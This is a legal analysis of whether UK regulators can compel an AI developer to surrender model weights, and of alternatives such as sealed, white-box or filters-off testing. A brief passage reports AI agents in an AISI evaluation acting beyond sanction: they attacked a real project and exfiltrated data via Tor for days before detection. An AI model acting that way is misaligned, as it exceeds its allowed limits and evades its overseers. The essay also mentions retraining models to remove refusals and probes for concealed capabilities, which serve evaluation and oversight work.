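Under the principle of legality, courts do not read general words in a statute as overriding fundamental rights unless the statute makes that intention clear. The usual authority is *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Simms* (1999). Two prisoners serving life sentences for murder wanted to talk to journalists who might investigate their claims of innocence, but the prison authorities would allow the visits only if the journalists promised not to publish what they learned. Although the prison rules gave the authorities broad control over visits, the House of Lords held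 that they did not authorise a blanket ban on such interviews. Lord Hoffmann explained that Parliament may not notice the full effect of general words. To override a basic right, Parliament must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost", as Lord Justice Bean and Mrs Justice Farbey restated the point in *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021).

The case most like the Model M notice is *Regina (Morgan Grenfell & Co Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002). A tax inspector had served a notice on a bank for documents that included confidential legal advice. The advice was obviously a document and fell within the wording of the power, but the House of Lords unanimously held that the power did not extend to it. Parliament could override a person's right to consult a lawyer in confidence only in unambiguous terms, according to CMS's *House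 of Lords reject Inland Revenue's claim to legally privileged documents*. A developer could therefore concede that weights are documents and still argue that general words aren't enough to compel their handover.

*Secretary of State for the Home Department v GG* (2009) also supports the developer's position. An anti-terrorism Act let the Home Secretary impose "any obligations" considered necessary to restrict a suspect, followed by a long list of examples, which included letting officials search the suspect's home and remove items for testing. The Court of Appeal held that the Act did not allow a requirement to submit to personal searches, because "general statutory words will not suffice" for invading a fundamental right unless the whole context makes Parliament's intention clear. "Any information", followed by a list of examples, is drafted similarly. The comparison is limited, however,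 because English law protects a person's body far more strongly than a company's files.

Privacy International's challenge concerned section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister issue a warrant for interference with "any property so specified". GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, used such warrants for computer hacking. A specialist tribunal had decided that a warrant only had to describe the property adequately, even if the description covered computers whose owners nobody could yet identify. Bean and Farbey disagreed, relying on cases from the 1760s, when the King's messengers arrested people and searched for papers under warrants that named no one. They held that the warrant itself had to make clear whose property, or which property, officers could interfere with. A warrant for "the mobile phone of any person conspiring to commit acts of terrorism" would be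 too vague, but one for any device used at a named internet café over the next six months would be specific enough.

The judges' refusal to read "any property" broadly in the Privacy International case seems to give the developer little help. The right at stake there was protection from general warrants, which let whoever carries out the search choose the target. A notice that names Model M's weights leaves no such choice, because the regulator has already made it. The first part of the notice, demanding "all information and documents relating to Model M", is much broader, but the company's own staff would do the searching. The tribunal had also held that "property" in section 5 included intangible property, and Privacy International did not challenge that ruling in the High Court. If anything, this part of the case shows a general word covering things like digital files.

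### Is a digital file like a privileged letter?

The developer needs its ownership of Model M to count as a fundamental right for this purpose. Some authority supports treating property rights that way. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the court held that the government could not search private property without legal authority, and described a person's papers as their "dearest property". Bean and Farbey treated that case as good law.

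The principle of legality is hard to apply to notices, because almost everything a regulator demands belongs to somebody, and much of it is confidential. If the principle protected all such material, a power to demand "any information" would cover only what a company didn't mind giving up. So Parliament must have meant these powers to override ordinary ownership and confidentiality, even though it didn't say so. That reasoning doesn't extend to legal privilege, because a tax inspector can do the job without reading a taxpayer's legal advice.

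A developer would argue that Model M, like the legal advice, cannot be obtained under general words. It could point out that regulators managed for decades without receiving working copies of anyone's main product, and that general words would still give them contracts, emails, test results and almost everything else. This is a good argument, but it does not identify a right that the law already recognises. Legal privilege protects a corner shop's letter to its solicitor as firmly as a bank's, however valuable the letter, and it is hard to see why a right in computer files should begin only when they are worth billions.

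The old presumption against taking property without compensation may help more, because a regulator that receives Model M pays nothing for it. During the First World War, the War Office took over a London hotel for military staff and refused to pay the compensation that a statute provided for. In *Attorney General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords made it pay, and Lord Atkinson said that judges should not read a statute as taking property without compensation unless its words clearly demand it.

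Unlike the hotel's owners, who lost the use of their building, the developer would still have Model M and could go on selling it. It would lose only exclusive possession, which English courts have been slow to treat as a loss of property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a student who got hold of an examination paper and read it before returning it was not guilty of stealing the information in it. But most of the value of weights comes from exclusive possession, and if a regulator's copy leaked, the loss would be permanent.

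So a company's ownership of a digital file probably engages the principle of legality less strongly than legal privilege, a house or a hotel does. Judges would be more likely to treat ownership as a reason to interpret doubtful words carefully, which is all that Diplock's advice requires. A developer would also rely on the human right to property, which raises a separate question of proportionality.

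### Doubtful words and punishment

If a penal provision has two reasonable meanings, judges are supposed to prefer the one that does not make the defendant liable. The rule played some part in *R v Munks* (1964), in which a man had wired a French window so that his wife received a severe electric shock when she opened it. An Act of 1861 made it an offence to set a "spring gun, mantrap, or other engine" to cause serious injury. The appeal court read "engine" to mean a machine, partly because the Act was penal, and quashed the conviction. Lord Leggatt said in *News Corp* that this reading was wrong, because in 1861 the word meant any ingenious contrivance. He accepted that the rule might apply to words that were ambiguous from the start.

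The rule is relevant to Model M because refusing a notice can lead to heavy fines and, under some Acts, to prosecution. But judges have still read criminal provisions broadly when the purpose was clear. They applied the offence of furious driving to bicycles, and the Court of Appeal held that a "document" in an offence about betting advertisements could be a page on a television screen.

The rule is mainly about fair warning, and a developer that receives a notice naming the weights knows exactly what the regulator wants. It doesn't know whether the demand is lawful, but it can ask a court to decide that before it refuses. The rule might settle a case in which the other arguments were evenly balanced, but it is unlikely to do more.

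### Does the regulator need the weights themselves?

Even if general words cover weights, a regulator must have a proper reason to demand them, and the test varies by Act. Ofcom's demand must be proportionate, the Information Commissioner must reasonably need the weights, and under the digital markets Act the CMA need only show that they are relevant. All three must also act rationally and use their powers for the purposes for which Parliament granted them. A regulator that has thought the matter through should meet the rationality test fairly easily.

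Most questions about a model call for facts about the weights, not the weights themselves. For example:

| What the regulator wants to know | What would usually answer it | Would it need its own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of Model M customers were using in March | Release records | No |
| Whether the model steers shoppers towards the developer's group | Answers to a set of test questions | Rarely |
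| Whether a rival is running an exact copy | A digital fingerprint of each company's files, which a short program can calculate | No |
| Whether a rival has retrained a stolen copy | A comparison of the two sets of weights | Possibly |
| Whether the model has memorised patients' records, when the developer's own tests look unreliable | Independent searches of the weights and very large numbers of queries | Possibly |

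In the last two rows, a developer could still offer to let an independent expert do the work on the developer's machines. A regulator that insisted on a copy would have to explain why it couldn't rely on that, perhaps because it suspected the developer of tampering with files or swapping checkpoints. The higher the stakes for the developer, the more convincing the explanation would have to be, at least under Acts that require proportionality. Under the digital markets Act, the CMA would have more discretion, and the developer would have to argue that no reasonable regulator would ask for the whole model when a test would do.

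### The likely result for Model M

In this example, the regulator has not explained in the notice what it wants to learn from the weights, and we know only that the investigation concerns a frontier model. The developer would probably defeat the demand for the weights, whichever Act the regulator was using, unless the regulator could give a good reason for it in court. The court might well uphold the rest of the notice, perhaps in a narrower form.

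This part of the conclusion is firmer because a judge could reach it in several ways. The judge might hold that weights are not information, that general words don't extend to a working model, or that the regulator did not need the weights. The third is the most likely, since it settles the dispute without deciding what "information" means for every UK regulator.

A notice would be harder to resist if the Commissioner had evidence that Model M was repeating patients' records, had caught the developer altering its test results, and asked for one named checkpoint for a limited time. General words would then probably be enough, but only just. There is a serious argument that Parliament must decide openly whether officials can take possession of a frontier model, and a judge impressed by *Morgan Grenfell* and *GG* could accept it without misreading any of these cases. The regulator's position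 would be stronger under the digital markets Act, where "information" expressly includes code and algorithms.

New legislation could also weaken the regulator's case. In *News Corp*, the majority noted that Parliament had expressly "extended" the tax exemption to digital newspapers in 2020, which would have been unnecessary if the word "newspapers" already covered them. If Parliament gave AISI an express power to obtain weights, developers could similarly argue that older notice powers that don't mention weights don't cover them.

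## How does producing a model differ from lending access to it?

A regulator that could not justify demanding its own copy of Model M might still learn most of what it needs while the weights stay with the developer. Outside testers already work this way with frontier models, by agreement. Several arrangements fall between a full copy and a written answer, and they differ in who holds the weights, what a tester can find out and what could leak.

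### A copy on the authority's own machines

Producing the model gives the authority the complete weights file, along with the inference code if the notice covers it. Officials can then question Model M without the developer seeing what they ask, and retrain it to find out what someone who stole it could make it do. They learn less about the product that customers use, because the developer's filters don't come with the file. The weights also don't show which safety tests the developer ran or how it responded to the results.

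*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the ability to read a model's internals, including its weights, as high-risk for both theft and accidental exposure. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, and draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They cover access by independent evaluators but not by government regulators. Google supported the project.

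Meta's LLaMA is an example of accidental exposure. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A leak from a regulator would be less likely, because the regulator would be a single recipient with official security rules. But if a model did leak, the regulator could not recall the copies strangers had downloaded, just as Meta could not.

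AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the July tests in which agents attacked a real software project, offers some evidence of how a British public body handles security around frontier models. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and contained the incident within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

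Nobody stole any weights, and AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, which a careful custodian of weights would not do. Still, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a two-terabyte model about 16 times in three days. AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and in its summary of an October update on them it acknowledges "the work that remains".

### Why a returned copy is not like a returned book

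An authority that sent Model M back would be giving the developer a file it already had, because copying leaves the original intact. Unlike the return of a library book, this would not show that the authority no longer had a copy. The developer would want that copy deleted, and deletion is hard to prove.

A digital fingerprint can show that the file an official deletes is the one the developer supplied, but it can't show that no other copy exists. Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, and the contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. Storage systems make backups automatically. Engineers may also have saved a compressed version to make testing cheaper, or a version retrained not to refuse requests. Neither would match the original's fingerprint, and both would be valuable to a thief.

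Encryption reduces the problem. If the authority stores the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every stored copy useless, including forgotten backups. The developer then needs to know only that nobody kept the key or saved the weights while they were decrypted for use. Hurel and colleagues include data-destruction requirements among the contractual protections that developers and evaluators should agree on. Such a term gives the developer a promise, and perhaps a right to audit, but does not prove that the data was destroyed.

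### A copy in a sealed environment

Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. To use one for Model M, the developer would encrypt the weights and send them to a server run by the authority or a neutral host. The two sides would agree on a testing program. When the program started, the chip would issue a signed fingerprint of it, and the developer's system would release the decryption key to the enclave only if the fingerprint matched that of the agreed program. Officials could then send in prompts and receive the agreed outputs, but not the weights. When testing ended, the developer would stop releasing the key.

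The authority might therefore have the file on its own server without being able to open it. The agreed program would determine what officials could learn, and it might let them examine the model's internal numbers as well as its answers. The outputs could still leak, and the protection could have flaws. Hurel and colleagues rate access to the computers that run a model as a medium risk for theft, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

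These tools may not be ready for the largest models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) concluded that they probably had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before testers could rely on them at scale. Enclaves also required all parties to be online at the same time.

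Joint control would be awkward in a contested investigation even if the technology worked perfectly. The developer would have to approve the testing program, so it would find out what the regulator was looking for, and it could stop the work by withholding the key.

### White-box work on the developer's premises

White-box access lets a tester see or change a model's internal numbers as well as see its answers. The weights can stay with the developer. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers can work on site or through an interface that runs their instructions on the developer's servers.

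Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each token. White-box access also lets the tester see all the activations, the intermediate numbers that a prompt produces inside the model, and retrain the model towards any goal.

The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose Model M reveals a particular patient's record in one answer out of every 10,000 to a certain question. A tester who asks that question 1,000 times and sees only the answers will probably miss it:

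chance of never seeing the record = 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%

A tester who already has the record and can see token probabilities can calculate the chance that the model will repeat it word for word, without waiting for it to appear in the output. Researchers used this method to measure memorised passages of novels. White-box access would also let the tester search for internal patterns associated with lying, or briefly retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability was absent or only suppressed.

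Researchers were already arguing in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than questions and answers, and more recent work is largely about giving testers more access without giving them the weights. Charnock and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and current practice and conclude that white-box access gives the most accurate assessments. In some of those studies, white-box methods found behaviour that questioning had missed entirely.

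When a developer lends access to a model, it keeps the weights file, but testers can still learn valuable information about the model. Token probabilities can reveal details of its design, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients (the slopes used in training) may help someone reconstruct some of its weights. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest form of access, because a malicious tester could remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. A developer can protect its customers from such changes by giving testers a separate copy that runs on the developer's machines.

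In October 2026 Anthropic went well beyond model access by giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

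METR's staff can learn things they could not learn from a weights file, such as how the company handles incidents. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. But Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It withholds architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

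A regulator that received Model M's checkpoint would automatically get much of its architecture from the configuration file and the headers of the weight files. Anthropic does not routinely show these details even to METR, its most trusted outside evaluator. Anthropic compares METR's role to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

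### Questions with the filters off

AISI's published accounts mostly describe sending questions and tasks to models with some of the developer's protections removed. AISI could switch off the cyber filters for its July tests because it is a "trusted testing partner". OpenAI has given it "helpful-only" models (with certain guardrails removed), prototype safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access to its systems at various stages of development.

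AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave it non-public tools and details of safeguards. It does not report receiving a closed model's weights there or in its account of the July incident.

Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access even when the filters are off, because testers still see only what the model writes, sometimes including its reasoning. Testers can learn a lot about what the model would do for a user who had bypassed the safeguards, and can test models that no customer has used. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

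The weights stay with the developer, so the most likely leaks are dangerous answers, methods for defeating safeguards and the testers' passwords. Someone could also train an imitation of the model on its answers, a risk that Hurel and colleagues rate as medium. That normally takes far more queries than a regulator would need to find out whether Model M favours certain shops.

The developer's control over the service is a bigger problem for a regulator. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can also withdraw access. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release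 Testing*.

The company can also usually see the regulator's questions. OpenAI has offered some testers "zero-data retention" where they needed it, meaning that it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers, but a company under investigation might not offer the same. The regulator would also have to trust that it was testing the version customers used. It could compare the answers with those of the public product, but any differences might come from the filters rather than the weights.

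### Watching the developer run its own tests

The least intrusive arrangement is for the developer to run the tests while officials watch, as Ofcom can require some companies to do by live video link. The developer keeps the weights, and officials receive only the results and perhaps a recording, so very little can leak beyond what appears on the screen.

Officials watching a demonstration over a shared screen can check that the company followed instructions and see what the model did, but if an answer surprises them, they may have to negotiate before asking a follow-up question. The developer could also run the demonstration on a better-behaved checkpoint, and officials would have difficulty telling. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and changed how the engine ran.

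### What Parliament did about encryption keys

Parliament has already had to choose between demanding information and demanding the key to it. Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 applies when an authority lawfully has encrypted material that it can't read. Under section 49, the authority can serve a notice on someone believed to hold the key, usually with a judge's permission. The notice must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime or securing the effective exercise of a statutory power. The authority must also have no reasonably practicable way to get the information in readable form without the notice.

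The person who receives the notice normally has to supply the information in readable form. They can use the key themselves and keep it, or choose to hand it over instead. Under section 51, the authority can insist on the key only if special circumstances would otherwise defeat the purpose of the notice, in whole or in part, and insisting is proportionate. For the police, a chief officer must have approved the direction to hand over the key, and the authority must notify an independent commissioner within seven days.

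When deciding whether to insist on the key, the authority must consider what other information the key would unlock and any harm to the recipient's business. Section 55 requires the authority to store the key securely and to destroy its records of the key once it no longer needs them. Anyone who suffers loss because the authority breaks these rules can sue.

A developer would say that Model M's weights are like a decryption key and its answers like the decrypted message. A regulator that gets the weights can obtain far more than the facts it is investigating, just as a key may open a company's entire archive, and handing them over could do the business great harm. The developer could argue that Parliament, having put so many conditions on demanding a key, is unlikely to have let officials take a whole model under a notice with almost no conditions.

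The comparison with decryption keys is a good one, but it fails where a regulator most needs the weights. Someone who has the decrypted message usually no longer needs the key, but a model's answers never replace the model, because officials can always think of another question. Parliament also wrote the two-tier rule expressly in 2000, and a judge can't simply add it to the Competition Act. The developer could still use the rule to argue about Parliament's likely intention, or about proportionality where the Act or the general law requires it.

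If the authority lawfully held an encrypted copy of the weights, it could also try to make the developer decrypt them with a notice under section 49 of the 2000 Act. It would have to meet all the conditions for a notice, and a court might object if the authority was evading the terms on which it received the file. Even so, encryption alone may not keep the weights out of an authority's reach.

### How litigants inspect source code

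Courts have long let one company's experts examine another's most valuable software. The federal court in Northern California, which hears many technology disputes, publishes a template order for patent cases. Under it, the owner makes its source code available in a locked room, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The other side's experts can read and search the code there but can't copy it to another device. They can request paper copies of limited portions that they reasonably need for the case, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

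English courts use similar arrangements, often called confidentiality clubs, that give access only to named people. In *OnePlus v Mitsubishi* (2020), the Court of Appeal said that no single form of order would suit every case. Under rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party can generally use documents it receives through disclosure only for that lawsuit, unless a court has read them or referred to them at a public hearing.

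These practices show that a company can be forced to reveal software to an opponent without giving up control of it. They would need some changes for Model M. An expert can learn a great deal by reading code but would have to run the weights to learn much from them, so the locked room would need access to expensive processors. The limit on printed pages would become a limit on which outputs the testers could take away.

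Litigation also shows the risk of working on machines that the other side controls. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the search data, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed this and blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested. A judge was already supervising the case and could decide how to respond. A regulator testing Model M on the developer's servers would need the same kind of protection for its work, and an ordinary information notice doesn't provide it.

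### Which arrangements the existing powers could support

"Make available", the phrase in the Californian order, would suit lending access better than the usual "provide", "give" or "produce". The closest British wordings are these:

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Nearest statutory words | Who might be able to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on the authority's machines | the authority and the developer | "produce", "give" or "provide", then "take copies" | most regulators with notice powers, if weights fall within them |
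| Sealed copy | the authority or a host, in encrypted form, and the developer | none that fits well | nobody clearly |
| White-box work on the developer's premises | the developer | "inspect", "examine", "check the operation of" | HMRC or the Information Commissioner, within their own fields |
| Officials' own questions, filters off | the developer | "generate" information, "perform" a test | Ofcom or the CMA, if the developer's staff enter the questions |
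| Watching the developer's tests | the developer | "view remotely", "observe" | Ofcom, the Information Commissioner or, after a default, the CMA |

A regulator might argue that a power to demand a copy includes a power to demand something less, and this holds for inspecting a file. Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998 lets the CMA specify where a company must produce a document, and the CMA could presumably name the developer's own office. But the section also lets officials copy what the company produces, so producing the weights at the office would not guarantee that they stayed there.

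A power to demand a copy of a model doesn't obviously include a power to demand access to it. Letting officials run Model M for three weeks would require the developer to provide processors, engineers and a secure connection, none of which it needs to provide when it copies a file. Lending access is safer for the developer than handing over a copy, but it takes more staff time and computing.

Section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 has the most useful wording for on-site work, because it lets HMRC officers "check the operation of" a computer as well as inspect it. That could cover watching Model M classify a company's sales for tax, and perhaps examining how it did so. The Information Commissioner's assessment notices could cover similar work where personal data are involved. Neither power looks broad enough for a general investigation of what a frontier model can do.

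The CMA could use its digital markets power to get close to white-box access without any official using the model. It could specify a test in which the developer's engineers ran a set of prompts with certain filters off and recorded the token probabilities, or even selected activations. The results would be "data", which the Act expressly counts as information. Ofcom could try the same under its power to make companies generate information. The main disadvantage is that good testers change their questions as they learn, so the notice would have to allow for new questions or the regulator would need to serve another.

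Existing powers plausibly support developer-run tests, and they might support a demand for a complete copy of the model if the regulator could justify it. They are weakest where officials would work on the model themselves while the developer kept control of the weights. Outside evaluators increasingly use this arrangement, which best balances what a tester can learn against the risk of a leak.

A regulator and a developer could still agree on access rather than a copy. The regulator might serve a notice for Model M's weights and then accept three weeks of white-box testing instead. The developer would have good reason to offer this, but if it withdrew access in the second week, the regulator could enforce only its original demand for a copy of the weights.

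## Would a compelled copy infringe copyright or breach confidence?

If the regulator demanded its own copy of Model M, officials would move the weights from a drive to a server, the server would probably back them up, and the inference code would load them into the memory of several processors. Each step makes another copy. Copyright law generally forbids copying someone's work without permission, and the law of confidence protects business secrets, so the developer's lawyers would probably raise both. How much either argument would help depends on what rights exist in weights, which is unsettled.

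### Who is the author of a trillion numbers?

The developer almost certainly has copyright in the inference code its engineers wrote, and probably in the model card. Whether it has copyright in the weights is a harder question. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer program is a literary work, but it has copyright only if it is original. Courts now take "original" to mean that the work is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects the author's creative choices.

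Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, sees three obstacles to copyright in weights under EU law, the source of the UK's originality test. Weights are numbers rather than text in a programming language, no programmer controls which numbers training produces, and each weight is purely functional.

The objection that weights are numbers people can't read is the weakest, because the same is true of a compiled program. The Supreme Court's ruling that a neural network is a computer program also helps the developer, though that case concerned patents.

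Sousa e Silva thinks the functional objection is the hardest to overcome. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original. That seems right for one weight, since there is only one way to write 0.0100. It is less convincing for the whole file, because the model's function doesn't dictate any particular set of numbers. An engineer can reorder the units within a layer, along with the matching weights, and get a different file that gives the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences. Training again from different random starting values would produce a model about as good, with different numbers throughout.

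But the training program and a random number generator determine which set results, so the problem of authorship returns. The engineers choose the design, the data and the rewards, and Sousa e Silva accepts that someone could call this enough control to make them authors. An English court would probably want to see their choices in the numbers themselves. In the single-weight model, the example required a weight of 1.5, so any other engineer would have got the same result. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, calls copyright in weights "doubtful" and notes that the High Court left the question open in the Getty case.

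An unusual rule in British law might fill the gap. Under section 9(3) of the 1988 Act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken". A developer that paid for the computers, collected the data and started the training run fits that description well. The protection lasts 50 years. Lord Young, then trade secretary, told Parliament that this was the first copyright legislation in the world to try to deal with artificial intelligence.

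Section 9(3) covers only original works, but judges have since tied originality to human creativity, which a work with no human author can't have. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) acknowledges the contradiction but considers it unlikely that a court would give the section no effect. It proposes removing the rule unless evidence of its value emerges. Of those who answered the question in the online survey, 78% did not want to keep it.

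The government's main reason is that AI can now produce text and pictures cheaply and in large quantities, so nobody needs copyright as an incentive. That reasoning doesn't fit weights, which are extremely expensive to produce, so a developer could have made a reasonable case for keeping the rule for them. For now the rule remains available but untested. Chambers reported in September that no legislation on AI and copyright was pending.

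Database right separately protects collections of independent items that are arranged systematically and can be looked up one by one. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the items. Sousa e Silva thinks weights could qualify, partly because the EU court has accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and partly because a simple search will find any number in the file.

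His argument has two weak points. The items in a database must keep their value when separated, and a single weight taken out of Model M is worth nothing. The EU court also held, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that investment in creating the contents doesn't count, and a training run creates the numbers. Sousa e Silva suggests that training collects and organises information that was already in the data. A court would probably find that strained, because training calculates the weights, just as the analyst who fitted the courier firm's line calculated the figure of 3.2 and did not find it among the timings. In any case, since Brexit a new database normally qualifies for the British right only if its maker is based in the UK, which would exclude a model trained by an American parent company.

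### Secrecy needs no author

Trade secret law avoids most of these problems. Under the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, as HSF Kramer (2018) summarises them, a trade secret is information that outsiders don't generally know, that is worth money for that reason, and that its holder has taken reasonable care to protect. It does not need an author. Rollits' *New Statutory law to Protect Trade Secrets* quotes the test for secrecy, which covers information that is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". The individual numbers in Model M's file are ordinary, but only the developer knows their order. The weights should qualify as long as the company encrypts the file, limits which staff can reach it and serves customers without releasing it. Mistral gave up that protection for Large 4 when it put the weights online, where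 anyone can get them without a notice.

The definition of a trade secret starts with the word "information", so a developer that sues a departing engineer for taking the weights has to plead that they are information. It would be awkward for the same company to tell the CMA that they are not. This wouldn't decide the case, because a word can have different meanings in different legislation. But the regulator's lawyers would cite the company's own employment contracts and security policies, and the judge would expect an explanation. The developer could answer that "information" in trade secret law has to cover anything a rival might steal, while a notice power serves a narrower purpose. I doubt many judges would be comfortable with that answer.

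### Would the authority need permission to copy?

If weights are protected by copyright, the developer doesn't infringe its own copyright by making the first copy, so the dispute would be about the copies the authority makes afterwards. Under section 17 of the 1988 Act, copying includes electronic storage and temporary copies, so loading the weights to run them counts as copying.

Under section 50(1), doing a particular act does not infringe copyright if an Act of Parliament has "specifically authorised" it, unless that Act provides otherwise. The developer would argue that a power to demand "any information" does not specifically authorise any act, least of all running a frontier model. The regulator would argue that "specifically" only requires the act to fall clearly within what the statute permits.

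The closest guidance concerns freedom of information law, which requires public bodies to give people recorded information on request but doesn't mention copying other people's works. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Intellectual property rights and disclosures under the Freedom of Information Act* (2020) nevertheless treats answering a request as an act that Parliament has authorised for copyright purposes. The 1709 Blog (2015), which covers copyright, gives the same explanation for why nobody relied on copyright to stop the release of Prince Charles's letters to ministers.

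If the ICO is right, a statute doesn't have to name the work or even the type of work. But this is a regulator's reading, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The reading also concerns supplying a copy, which the Freedom of Information Act plainly requires. Few notice powers, however, mention using what the company supplies.

Storing the weights poses little legal risk for the regulator, because the CMA's digital markets power, like several others, expressly lets it "take copies". Running the model also copies the weights into a computer's memory, but opening a spreadsheet does the same on a smaller scale, and Parliament presumably meant the CMA to be able to open the spreadsheets it demands. Retraining Model M to remove its refusals is different because it produces an altered model, which is hard to read into the words "take copies". Section 50(3) preserves any other defence of statutory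 authority, so the regulator could still argue that retraining was a necessary part of its task.

Drafters can remove this sort of doubt with express words. The ICO's *Regulation 12(5)(c)* explains that the rules on access to environmental information disapply "any enactment or rule of law" that would prevent disclosure. A developer could point out that the notice powers contain no provision as broad.

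The regulator may not need section 50, because other exceptions in the 1988 Act apply to particular settings:

| Section | What it permits | How it might apply to Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | anything done for parliamentary or judicial proceedings | copies made for an appeal or a court case |
| 46 | anything done for the proceedings of a statutory inquiry | copying, running and perhaps retraining in a formal investigation |
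| 48 | copying by the Crown, for the purpose for which it received the work or a related one the owner could have foreseen | weights that a developer sends to HMRC or AISI |
| 50 | acts "specifically authorised" by an Act | storage, probably running, doubtfully retraining |

Section 46 is by far the most useful to a regulator. Its definition of a statutory inquiry includes any investigation that legislation requires or empowers someone to carry out, which covers a CMA cartel case as well as a public inquiry. Since the section applies to "anything done", it doesn't matter whether Parliament anticipated running a model. A developer might argue that "proceedings" means only hearings and other formal stages, but an investigation consists mostly of collecting and examining evidence, so that reading would exclude most of the work of the investigations the definition includes.

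The regulator in the Model M example is conducting an investigation, so it could rely on section 46. Ofcom would have more trouble if it used its notice power for general research, because it would have to rely on section 50. It can't use section 48 because it is not part of the Crown. AISI has no statutory powers, so it depends on section 48 and the terms of its agreements with developers. Database right adds little to the developer's case because it has its own versions of the inquiry and Crown exceptions, in *Exceptions to Database Right for Public Administration* and *The Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997*.

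These exceptions also cover works that a model has memorised. If Model M has memorised most of a novel, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first Harry Potter book, a copy of the weights may also be a copy of the novel, which the novelist has not agreed to. Section 46 applies to anybody's copyright, so neither the developer nor the regulator would infringe the novelist's copyright by copying the file for the investigation.

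### Secrets that belong to other people

A developer that hands over its own secret breaks no duty of confidence, because that duty is owed to the developer. But it may have promised confidentiality to others. For example, a hospital group might have paid for a version of Model M trained on its records, or a publisher might have licensed its archive to the developer on confidential terms.

English courts have long held that a duty of confidence gives way to legal compulsion. In *Parry-Jones v Law Society* (1967), a solicitor objected that producing his accounts and related documents to his professional body would breach his clients' confidence. The Court of Appeal rejected this, and Lord Justice Diplock explained that a contractual duty of confidence is subject to each party's duty to obey the law. Regulation 3 of the 2018 Regulations, as quoted by the law firm Prettys, makes disclosing a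 trade secret unlawful where it is a breach of confidence, so a disclosure that the law compels should also be lawful under trade secret law.

Section 131 of the Data Protection Act 2018 goes further, providing that no rule of law restricting disclosure prevents a person from giving the Information Commissioner information necessary for the Commissioner's functions. So the hospital group couldn't stop the developer from complying, whatever its contract said.

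All this depends on the notice being valid. If weights turned out not to be "information" or "documents" under the Act in question, the law would not have compelled the developer to send them, and the hospital group could argue that the developer had disclosed the group's secret voluntarily. A British notice might also be a poor defence to a claim in an American court. A cautious developer would therefore tell its partners about the demand and might ask a court to rule before it complied. Its duty of confidence to third parties is a good reason to test a doubtful notice, but not to refuse a valid one.

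### What follows the file

Once an authority has the weights, the law of confidence begins to protect the developer. In *R (Ingenious Media Holdings plc) v Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs* (2016), the head of tax at HMRC had spoken off the record to two journalists from The Times about a businessman whose company had promoted film investment schemes, and the paper quoted some of the remarks. HMRC relied on a provision that let officials disclose information "for the purposes of a function" of the department, and argued that good relations with the press helped it collect tax. The High Court and the Court of Appeal accepted this.

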